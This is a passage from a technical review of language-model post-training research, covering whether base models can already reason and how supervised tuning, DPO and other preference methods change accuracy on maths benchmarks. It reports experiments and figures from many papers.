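A majority vote would have chosen 60 here. Choosing the most probable response doesn't work well either, because the model often assigns a higher probability to a short direct answer than to a worked one. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, PaLM-2 Large solved 44% with greedy decoding, 37% when Wang and Zhou picked the most probable of the ten responses, and 72% when they picked by margin. They read the responses with the largest margins and found that 88% contained a chain of thought.

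On all of GSM8K, the base model solved 34.8% of problems with greedy decoding and 63.2% with branching, while its instruction-tuned version solved 67.8%. Ordinary sampling, with a vote over ten responses, reached only 40.6% because nearly all of the responses started with a direct answer. Branching does better because it forces the responses to begin differently.

*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on other models. With Llama-3.1-8B, branching raised the score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 36.3% and on MultiArith from 38.8% to 72.3%. It did not help on a yes-or-no task about sports, where the score went from 51.6% to 51.0%. The more recent *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that forcing every answer to start with the same word produces part of the gain that reinforcement learning does.

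### What the remaining gap means

Branching closed 28.4 points of the 33-point accuracy gap between the PaLM-2 Large base model and its tuned version. The remaining 4.6 points could come from something tuning taught or from solutions that ten branches missed, since Wang and Zhou found that more branches usually raised the base model's accuracy. They also got 75.1% from the base model by asking it to think step by step, with one greedy response per question. That is higher than the tuned model's 67.8%, but a fair comparison would give the tuned model the same request.

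Tuned models also gained from branching. These are Wang and Zhou's results for Mistral-7B, in per cent. In the "year parity" task, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, which is easier if it first writes down the year.

| Task | Base, greedy | Base, branching | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
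| Year parity | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

On two of the three tasks, the base model with branching beat the tuned model without it, but only the base model had ten branches to choose from in that comparison. When both use branching, the tuned model's lead on year parity shrinks from 27.2 points to 7.5, so tuning seems to have mostly changed the model's habits on that task. The lead shrinks less on the arithmetic tasks, from 21.3 to 13.1 on GSM8K and from 23.5 to 20.8 on MultiArith. There, tuning either improved the arithmetic itself or made good solutions easier for branching to find.

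The tuned model also improved, which shows that tuning had not fully changed the habit Wang and Zhou found, of sometimes trying to answer directly. More branches made less difference to tuned models than to base models, which suggests that tuning had already moved most of the worked solutions into the first few branches.

Branching helped less as problems got longer. Wang and Zhou had PaLM-2 Large track whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had each flipped it or left it alone. Branching raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55% with four, which is not much better than guessing. The model often wrote out the process but lost track of the coin. On nested arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Wang and Zhou conclude that correct chains were available for solutions of one or two steps but became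 hard to find at three or more. On tasks like these, they think worked examples teach the model a method rather than bring out one it already has.

The reason a tuned model outperforms its base model may depend on the kind of tuning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain by steering the base model. Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour, such as checking a result. A tuned model's activations determined which behaviour to trigger and when, and the base model wrote the text. On maths benchmarks, this recovered about 76% of the gap between base and tuned models for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but only about 11% for four that had learned by imitating another model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement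 learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation can add new ones.

The 76% doesn't measure what the base model could achieve alone, because the tuned model determined when to apply the vectors, and Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the tuned model's choice of tokens. The 11% is also hard to interpret, because a better way of steering might recover more.

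### Blocking the words a model prefers

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, made the task harder by banning the model's most probable next token whenever it would start a new word, so the model had to use the next most probable one. Harsher versions banned the top two, four or eight. They applied the bans only at the start of words, because banning tokens mid-word cut GSM8K accuracy to 5% or less, probably by garbling the text. Every prompt included two solved examples and called for a chain of thought, so base models had the same cue as tuned ones to write out steps.

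They then calculated retention:

R = problems solved both normally and with blocking / problems solved normally.

This is how much each model retained on GSM8K with only the top token banned:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |

With the top eight tokens banned, the tuned Gemma model still retained 51%, while every base model fell below 8%.

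The tuned models did not have an easier test. Kamijo and colleagues measured how unlikely each forced token was compared with the preferred one, in bits:

ΔS = log₂ p(preferred) − log₂ p(forced).

If a model gives its first choice a probability of 90% and its second 5%, switching to the second lowers the log-probability by about 4.2 bits. At 50% and 25%, the drop is 1 bit. Tuned models are usually more certain of their first choice, so in the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, blocking caused a larger drop in the tuned models than in their base models, yet the tuned models still retained more.

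The tuned Llama-3.1-8B model showed no such benefit. Kamijo and colleagues read its failures and found few simple arithmetic errors. More often, the model repeated a fragment until it ran out of tokens or never stated an answer. In one problem that required averaging 30 and 20 minutes, it kept dividing 60 by 2. Doubling the token limit did not help. The benefit reappeared at 70 billion parameters, where the tuned Llama model kept 75% of its normal score and the base model kept 36%.

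The gap was small on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that don't require a chain of reasoning, where the Llama-3.1-8B base model retained 53% and its tuned version 45%. In the other families, the benefit of tuning seems to be specific to long solutions rather than a general tolerance of odd wording. Results on multiple-choice questions and code provide little evidence, because blocking can ban the answer letter or a keyword that the program needs. Every model scored close to zero on the coding benchmark HumanEval.

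The Qwen2.5-7B comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Its base model retained 8%, but the smaller 3B base model retained 23% and the 14B one 52%, so the 7B figure looks unusually low. At 32B, the base model retained 59% and the tuned model 93%. That is still a large difference, but the base model kept more than half of its solutions after leaving its preferred wording. The results for the different Qwen sizes and for the 70B Llama model come from only 100 problems each.

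### How both results can hold

Wang and Zhou changed one token and then let the model generate the rest without interference, whereas Kamijo and colleagues interfered at nearly every word. A base model can therefore contain a good solution that it completes when given the right start and left alone, but fails to complete when the interference continues.

The difference is large because small risks compound. Suppose a solution has 60 forced words, each with the same chance of derailing it, and the model never recovers once derailed. A retention of 48% corresponds to a risk of about 1.2% per word, and 8% to a risk of about 4.1%. Tuning that reduced the risk by only three percentage points per word would produce the whole gap for Qwen2.5-7B. With a single changed token, the same reduction would barely affect retention.

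Tuning can make a worked solution the model's usual response, and in most of the families tested it also makes the model better at continuing after an awkward word. The second benefit matters little when the model answers a familiar kind of question with greedy decoding and its first choice of word isn't blocked. It could matter more when sampling picks an unlikely word or an application restricts the wording. Kamijo and colleagues found the same pattern with random sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. However, their test is much harsher than ordinary use, so retention does not estimate how often a base model fails in practice.

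### What a failed test shows

A successful test is good evidence that the ability was there before tuning. If branching nearly doubles a base model's score without using the answer key, the solutions must come from the base model's weights. The model may still have learned them from something other than ordinary web text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for example, concludes that the Qwen2.5 base models reflect on their answers because their pretraining included synthetic data. Tuning is also still useful, because branching takes ten responses per question and needs an answer that a program can find and compare.

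A failed test shows only that the methods tried did not work, not that the base model lacks the ability. Wang, Dravid and colleagues searched for a fixed opening that would make Llama-3.1-8B reason well on every question and found none. But Luo and colleagues doubled the same model's GSM8K score by choosing a different opening for each question.

Branching can miss solutions too. Luo and colleagues found that the most probable first tokens often lead to the same mistake. When asked what three wars had in common, a model called them "diplomatic initiatives" after each of its three most probable first tokens and reached "historical wars" only after the eighth. Their method therefore starts its ten branches from the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. Together with other changes to the procedure, this raised Llama-3.1-8B to 41.7% on GSM8K, but it did worse than plain branching on Mistral-7B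 and Gemma-7B.

An unsuitable template can also cause a failure by itself, as in the test by Liu and colleagues. Using solved examples instead, often the default way to test a base model, can lower the score too. The same Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model scored 61.6% on MATH-500 with four solved examples and 69.0% with the question alone.

A model can also represent something without acting on it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector, taken from a base model's activations, that makes the reasoning-tuned version go back and reconsider its work. The vector does not have this effect on the base model. Tuning seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour here, so whether the base model already had the ability depends on whether the representation alone counts as having it.

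Reading the base model's failed responses helps show why it failed. If it keeps giving answers without steps, the test did not get it to reason, and a different phrase, template or set of branches is worth trying. If it writes out the steps but gets them wrong, as PaLM-2 Large did with the longer series of coin flips, asking for steps in another way is less likely to help, and a tuned model that solves the same problems has probably become more accurate at the steps.

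## Supervised tuning: how much it adds and which examples help

Researchers disagree about whether supervised tuning teaches a model to solve new problems or only to put answers it could already produce into the form users want. If tuning changes only presentation, a small set of well-written example responses should be enough, but if it also adds skill, developers need many solutions to problems like the ones the model will face.

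### FLAN and the effect of model size

FLAN was an early large test of instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on 62 existing datasets, which they rewrote as instructions and sorted into 12 groups by type of task. To test one group, they tuned a version of the model without any data from that group, so practice on the same kind of question could not explain a gain. With no solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

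Learning to follow instructions seems to explain much of the gain from tuning. When the training data kept the questions and answers but left out the instructions, the tuned model did substantially worse on new kinds of task. Tuning helped little where instructions were redundant. On seven tasks that asked the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, as it had already been trained to do in pretraining, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

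In the FLAN experiments, tuning raised the average score on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity learning the training tasks. That threshold no longer holds, since tuning more than doubled Llama3-3B's score on MATH-500, although the model's developers may have trained it on similar problems. FLAN also provides little evidence about long solutions, because most of its tasks were types such as translation and reading comprehension, and its training answers were at most 256 tokens long.

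### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, the model can already write in many styles, and tuning picks out the style of a helpful assistant.

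If so, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from forums and how-to articles. People who compared models' responses to 300 new prompts judged LIMA's equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of Alpaca, which was tuned on 52 times as many examples. In experiments with a 7B model, using up to 16 times as much data from one source did not improve response ratings, but filtering the data for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

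These ratings measure how good a response seems to a reader. Typical prompts were requests for parenting advice, a recipe or a comedy sketch, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model can do a ten-step calculation correctly.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis one token at a time. They had a tuned model write a response by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave its base model the same question and the response so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", and the two models differed most near the start of a response.

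They then tried to get the same behaviour from base models by prompting alone. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of a description of a helpful assistant and three fixed example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. OpenAI's models graded the responses from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official tuned version, and the Llama-2-7b base model averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

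The token comparison makes the two models look more alike than they would be on a long problem. At every position, the base model reads text written by the tuned model, so in a maths solution it would have correct working to continue from. A small share of changed tokens can also decide the result. If 6% of the tokens in a 200-token solution differ, one wrong digit among those 12 tokens is enough to spoil the answer. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and interactive agents.

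### Objections from tasks with checkable answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced ratings with accuracy. They tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples and tested them on maths, coding, multi-hop questions and instruction following. Scores roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

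where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise the score by about 58%. Each extra example adds less than the one before, but the curve never levels off. (Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the law must fail eventually.)

GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of error, for the base model and for versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. The model learned the expected format from 100 examples and improved little on it with more data. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew.

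This is good evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough, but weaker evidence about where the ability comes from. A model that makes fewer reasoning errors may have learned to reason better, or it may more reliably apply a method it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from deeper changes inside the network. A model's last layer multiplies its internal state h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. They froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained only a correction ΔW, so that the scores

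(W + ΔW)h

gave probabilities as close as possible to those of the chat version. The resulting model can change which words it prefers, but it processes the text before each word exactly as the base model does. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Model | Base | With URIAL prompt | Tuned on LIMA's examples | New output layer only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
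| Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

Changing the output layer alone recovered 53% of the chat version's gain on maths problems at 7B and 62% at 13B, so over half of the improvement required no change to the model's internal processing. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to reasoning and the use of context, which a new output layer cannot improve. On a test of harmful requests, the same change recovered the whole effect of tuning.

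The prompt and LIMA's examples recovered less than the new output layer did, so their failure to match a tuned model does not show that the missing part is deep. The new layer had an advantage because it was trained on the chat model's full probabilities rather than on a few example answers.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the amount of information needed to get a given score. For a task T and a target score δ, the task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

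C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

A program that solved 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would have to understand English, plan the steps and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

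No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. Each length they report is therefore an upper bound on the shortest possible length. Their programs were Python scripts containing a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. They did not count standard code libraries towards the length.

On their own, the base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%. Much of that length is probably overhead, since the bare script for the prompting methods is 3,704 bits. A program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, raised the model's score to only 78.4%.

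They use these figures to answer both objections. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising with more data is compatible with the hypothesis if a small amount of information is enough for most of the score and the last few points require much more. As for Chen and colleagues' test, retraining the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced a program that was neither short nor accurate, so that method's failure to recover the whole gain doesn't mean that the rest requires a lot of information.

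Tuning makes high scores reachable with much shorter programs. The 7B Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. For the tuned version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Tuning can also raise the best score, which went from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model.

But both models' tuning sets included GSM8K training data, so part of the change may come from practice on the same kind of problem. The comparison also doesn't isolate supervised tuning. The tuned checkpoints had been through every tuning stage, and the base checkpoints appear to predate the middle stage of pretraining, which for Olmo 3 includes instructions and worked reasoning.

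Another limit of the definition is that it counts a program's length but not its running time, so a short script that started weeks of training would count as a superficial change even if the model learned a new skill. A low complexity shows that a task needs little added information, but not that only the format changed.

Some supporters of the hypothesis claim more than the evidence shows. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning, and concludes that no amount of later training can bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining. The result suggests that this model was already close to being able to reason at that level, but it does not rule out that longer tuning would add an ability to some other model.

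### Worked solutions, and what can be wrong with them

For multi-step tasks, the examples should include the intermediate steps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies in which models tuned on answers alone did much worse or generalised poorly. The evidence on solution length is more mixed. Some studies find that models learn more from longer solutions, while another finds that solutions can be too long as well as too short. In that study, the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases as the model becomes more capable.

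Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which features of worked solutions matter. They took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, damaged copies of them in different ways, and tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. That model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests the effect of adding long reasoning to an instruct model. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

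| Solutions used for tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and that the content of each step has little effect. The claim about structure is well supported. Shuffling the steps removed the entire gain, which is consistent with the model having to learn how each step follows from earlier ones. Deleting the reasoning left a tidy step-by-step explanation, but training on it made the model worse than before. The deleted parts contained the false starts and corrections, which Tsui found are rare in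 ordinary tuning data.

The claim about content is less convincing. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% by chance), and each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies would still rank the correct digit first. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model can't learn which is correct, which would explain the drop from 62.0 to 2.7. Solutions with wrong final answers may also contain mostly correct steps. So the results show that a model can learn from noisy solutions, but not that the correctness of the steps is unimportant.

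Some of the smaller gaps are also uncertain. Wrong final answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, but 2.5 of those points came from three problems on AIME 2024.

### Corrupted examples followed by reinforcement learning

Errors in the examples may matter less if reinforcement learning comes next. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model. They read hundreds of the model's wrong answers, identified six common kinds of mistake and wrote a program to insert them into correct GSM8K solutions. For example, the program might change 6 × 2 = 12 to 8 × 2 = 16 and recalculate every later line to match. They varied the kind of mistake, its position and the share of corrupted solutions to produce 361 training sets, including a clean one.

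With supervised tuning alone, pass@2 accuracy fell from 43.61% on the clean set to an average of 13.80% when every solution was corrupt. A mistake in the first equation lowered accuracy more than one in the last. Misra and colleagues then trained each model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to the original problems. Accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst case ended only 1.83 points below the model that started from clean solutions.

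Misra and colleagues also tried examples with almost no content. Each was three lines long and contained a single sum, and in one version the sums were nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Reinforcement learning gave 69.30% after supervised tuning on eight of these nonsense examples, 60.71% after tuning on the clean GSM8K solutions, and 35.00% with no supervised tuning. They infer that supervised tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works.

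Part of this advantage may come from the grader. It accepted an answer only if it followed a specific marker, so a model that had never seen the format could have correct answers marked wrong and miss rewards in training. The advantage also shrank with more attempts per problem. With 32, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone reached 80.1%, less than ten points behind the others.

The ranking of the starting sets is uncertain too. Eight examples with correct sums led to a score of 60.93%, over eight points lower than the score from eight examples with nonsense sums. It is hard to see why nonsense sums would teach more, so chance differences between training runs may be large. Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, but the final scores after the GSM8K sets were so close together that there was little variation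 to predict.

These results all come from one small model and one set of easy problems. They also depend on a second stage with a reliable way to check answers. A developer who stops after supervised tuning doesn't get the correction that stage provides, and in this experiment bad examples lowered the score after supervised tuning alone by about 30 points.

### Relevant data, broad data and a model's own knowledge

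When the target task is known, relevant examples work better than general ones. Llama-3 8B solved 46.5% of the GSM8K test after Raghavendra and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 solved GSM8K problems, compared with 14.7% when they used LIMA's 1,000 general examples instead. On multi-hop questions, it scored 36% after tuning on 1,000 relevant examples and 21% after tuning on LIMA.

The advantage of broad data is that it prepares a model for tasks its developers did not anticipate. FLAN's average score on unseen tasks generally rose as Wei, Bosma and colleagues added groups of tasks to the training data. But covering many tasks is not enough to preserve a model's reasoning ability. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which tuning Llama-13B on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of over 1,600 tasks, cut its score on the BBH reasoning benchmark from 36.9 to 2.8. A likely cause is that most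 answers in that collection are short, so the model learned to answer without working through the steps.

Tuning examples can also lead a model to make unfounded claims. For *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024), experts marked false or unhelpful passages in tuned models' responses. About 72% of the marked phrases also appeared in the tuning data. When asked for the longest word in English, one model answered "Hooptown U.S.A.", a nickname for the city of Spokane that came from an unrelated training example. Tuning had lowered the probability of the start of the right word from 61.6% to 38% and raised that of the "H" in "Hooptown" from 12.1% to 49.2%.

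Tuning on long answers made a model more likely to make up facts. A model tuned on LIMA's detailed responses tended to keep writing after it had run out of facts. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the same responses and tuned a second model on the shortened versions. In about half of the comparisons, only the first model made up facts.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) address the cause more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They rewrote the training responses to keep only claims the base model could recall consistently. For Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, this reduced false statements while largely preserving general abilities. Rewriting responses this way may also help on multi-step tasks that depend on facts.

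Ghosh and colleagues also claim more broadly that instruction tuning does not improve a model's knowledge or skills. They find that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, teaches a model only how to begin responses and which style to use. But they tested open-ended chat, not maths. When Li and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 7,000 worked solutions, the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved rose from 16.7% to 40.0%. So the limit Ghosh and colleagues observed probably has more to do with the chat data than with LoRA.

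### Imitating a stronger model

Many developers get their examples from a stronger model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that training on such examples improved the style of open models and their ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Two years later, Li and colleagues had far better results when they tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Qwen's score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

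The examples probably explain much of the difference. A polished chat reply gives a stronger model's final answer, while R1's solutions also show how it tried approaches, checked them and changed course. Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments suggested that imitating such solutions can add new behaviours. But Li and colleagues also started from a much stronger model, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the data.

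A stronger model's solutions can still be a poor match for the student. Yu and colleagues warn that training a student on text unlike its own output could damage abilities it already has. Some developers therefore train the student on its own correct solutions, or on the teacher's solutions to which the student assigns the highest probability. One study in the survey found that solutions paraphrased by a language model could be better training data than solutions written by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

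### Signs of form without substance

It is a warning sign when readers or AI judges prefer a model's answers but its accuracy stays low. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the two Llama-3 8B models' answers to GSM8K problems. It preferred the model tuned on LIMA's examples 84.4% of the time and the one tuned on solved problems 0.24% of the time, although the second model was right three times as often. GPT-4o apparently favoured the conversational style. It preferred the more accurate model on multi-hop questions, so such judgements are unreliable but not always wrong.

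Tuning can also make a model write longer answers and correct itself more often without improving its reasoning. Li and colleagues tuned a model on solutions with 67% of the reasoning steps deleted. It then wrote nine times as much as before and used words such as "Alternatively" and "Wait" 45 times as often, but its average score fell by about three points, to 53.5.

The sign to look for in a single answer is a well-organised solution with a wrong step. Chen and colleagues give the example of a customer who buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The Llama 2 base model added the three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With only its output layer changed, it set out the problem properly and got the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat version got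 the total right. When the base model was given the chat version's working up to the total, its top prediction for the first digit was still 8.

An evaluator can see which errors tuning reduced by sorting the wrong answers on a whole test, before and after tuning, into errors of format, reasoning and arithmetic. If only format errors decreased, a clearer prompt might have achieved the same gain without training.

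## Preference and safety tuning: why they can lower accuracy on long solutions

Preference tuning and safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, can both lower maths scores, sometimes drastically, even when the training examples have little to do with maths.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with example answers and then with RLHF. People preferred its responses to GPT-3's, but it did worse on several public benchmarks, including French-to-English translation and DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or adding up numbers from a passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax.

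Their remedy was to mix some pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The objective became

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(z)],

where z is a text from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the new term. An update that made the model worse at predicting ordinary text now lowered the objective, even if it raised the reward. This reduced the losses without making people like the responses less, and it worked better than simply increasing β. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of the benchmarks.

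### One verdict for many steps

A preference label is an imprecise way to correct a long solution because it doesn't identify the wrong step. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. Both solutions in the pair correctly calculate the discounted price as $10.80. The preferred solution subtracts this from $20 and gets $9.20 in change. The rejected one subtracts the full price of $12 and gets $8.

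Suppose a rejected solution has five steps and only one is wrong. The "rejected" label applies to all five, so standard DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the wrong one, as Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Full-Step-DPO*. Identifying one wrong step among five takes about 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5), and one among 50 takes about 5.6, but the label carries at most one bit.

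Training on many pairs can partly make up for this, because correct steps also appear in preferred solutions, so some of the undeserved penalties and rewards cancel out. But the noise grows with length, since nearly every step of a long rejected solution may be correct. A preferred solution may also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, in which case training can reward the faulty steps.

Preference labels may not measure accuracy. Developers often collect preferences about general conversation, where tone, layout and detail can decide which response wins. Style apparently had the same effect when GPT-4o judged maths answers for Raghavendra and colleagues. A reward model that learns such preferences can also make the tuned model overconfident.

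### What the DPO loss rewards

DPO starts from the same RLHF objective, without the pretraining term. For any reward r, the model that maximises it is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to 1. So the best model keeps the reference model's probabilities but shifts them towards responses with high rewards. Solving for the reward gives

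r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference. The loss for one pair is

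−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)).

Here Δ⁺ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus its log-probability under the reference model. Δ⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected response.

With β = 0.1, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ both start at zero and the loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then lowers the log-probability of the preferred solution by 2 and that of the rejected solution by 12, the margin, Δ⁺ − Δ⁻, is 10, and the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.313. The loss is lower even though the preferred solution is now about seven times (e²) less likely than before. The rejected solution is about 160,000 times less likely, and the probability lost by both has gone to other responses, which may be right or wrong.

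The loss depends only on the margin between the two solutions, so it would be the same if the preferred solution had become 148 times more likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely.

The DPO loss also measures change from the reference model, so it can fall while the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that after DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs.

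DPO is especially prone to making the preferred solution less likely when the two solutions are nearly identical. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work by Pal and colleagues on pairs in which a single token decides which solution is right, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. The tokens before the changed digit are the same in both solutions, so they cancel out of the loss. After that digit, DPO lowers the probability of the tokens in the rejected solution. Because the same weights produce the almost identical text that follows the correct digit, the preferred solution can become less likely too.

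### Chat preferences and maths scores

Meng and colleagues compared nine preference-tuning methods, including DPO and their own SimPO, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. They started from two base models that they had first tuned on conversations and two official Instruct models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

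Some of the methods train the model to imitate the preferred response, using a supervised loss, as well as to favour it over the rejected one. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Method | Supervised loss | Mistral, from base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3, from base | Llama-3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 |
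| RRHF | Yes | −23.35 | −2.73 | −2.04 | −2.58 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | +5.61 | −0.84 | +2.50 | −2.12 |
| CPO | Yes | +4.93 | −1.75 | +0.61 | −1.29 |
| ORPO | Yes | +14.02 | −3.64 | +3.72 | −4.10 |
| DPO | No | −6.37 | −0.16 | −7.65 | −18.88 |
| IPO | No | −0.99 | −1.07 | −23.65 | −10.46 |
| KTO | No | +10.38 | −1.67 | −7.35 | −11.68 |
| R-DPO | No | −10.01 | −3.49 | −7.05 | −24.79 |
| SimPO | No | −5.92 | −5.24 | −14.78 | −17.97 |

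Accuracy fell in 29 of the 36 comparisons, while chat ratings went up. DPO lowered the Llama-3 Instruct model's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.69% to 49.81%. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by an AI, the same training raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 26.0% to 40.3%.

Six of the seven gains came from methods with a supervised loss. On Llama-3 Instruct, those methods lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points, while the others lowered it by 10 to 25. A supervised loss does not always prevent a large drop, however. RRHF has one, and it lowered accuracy by 23 points on the tuned Mistral base model.

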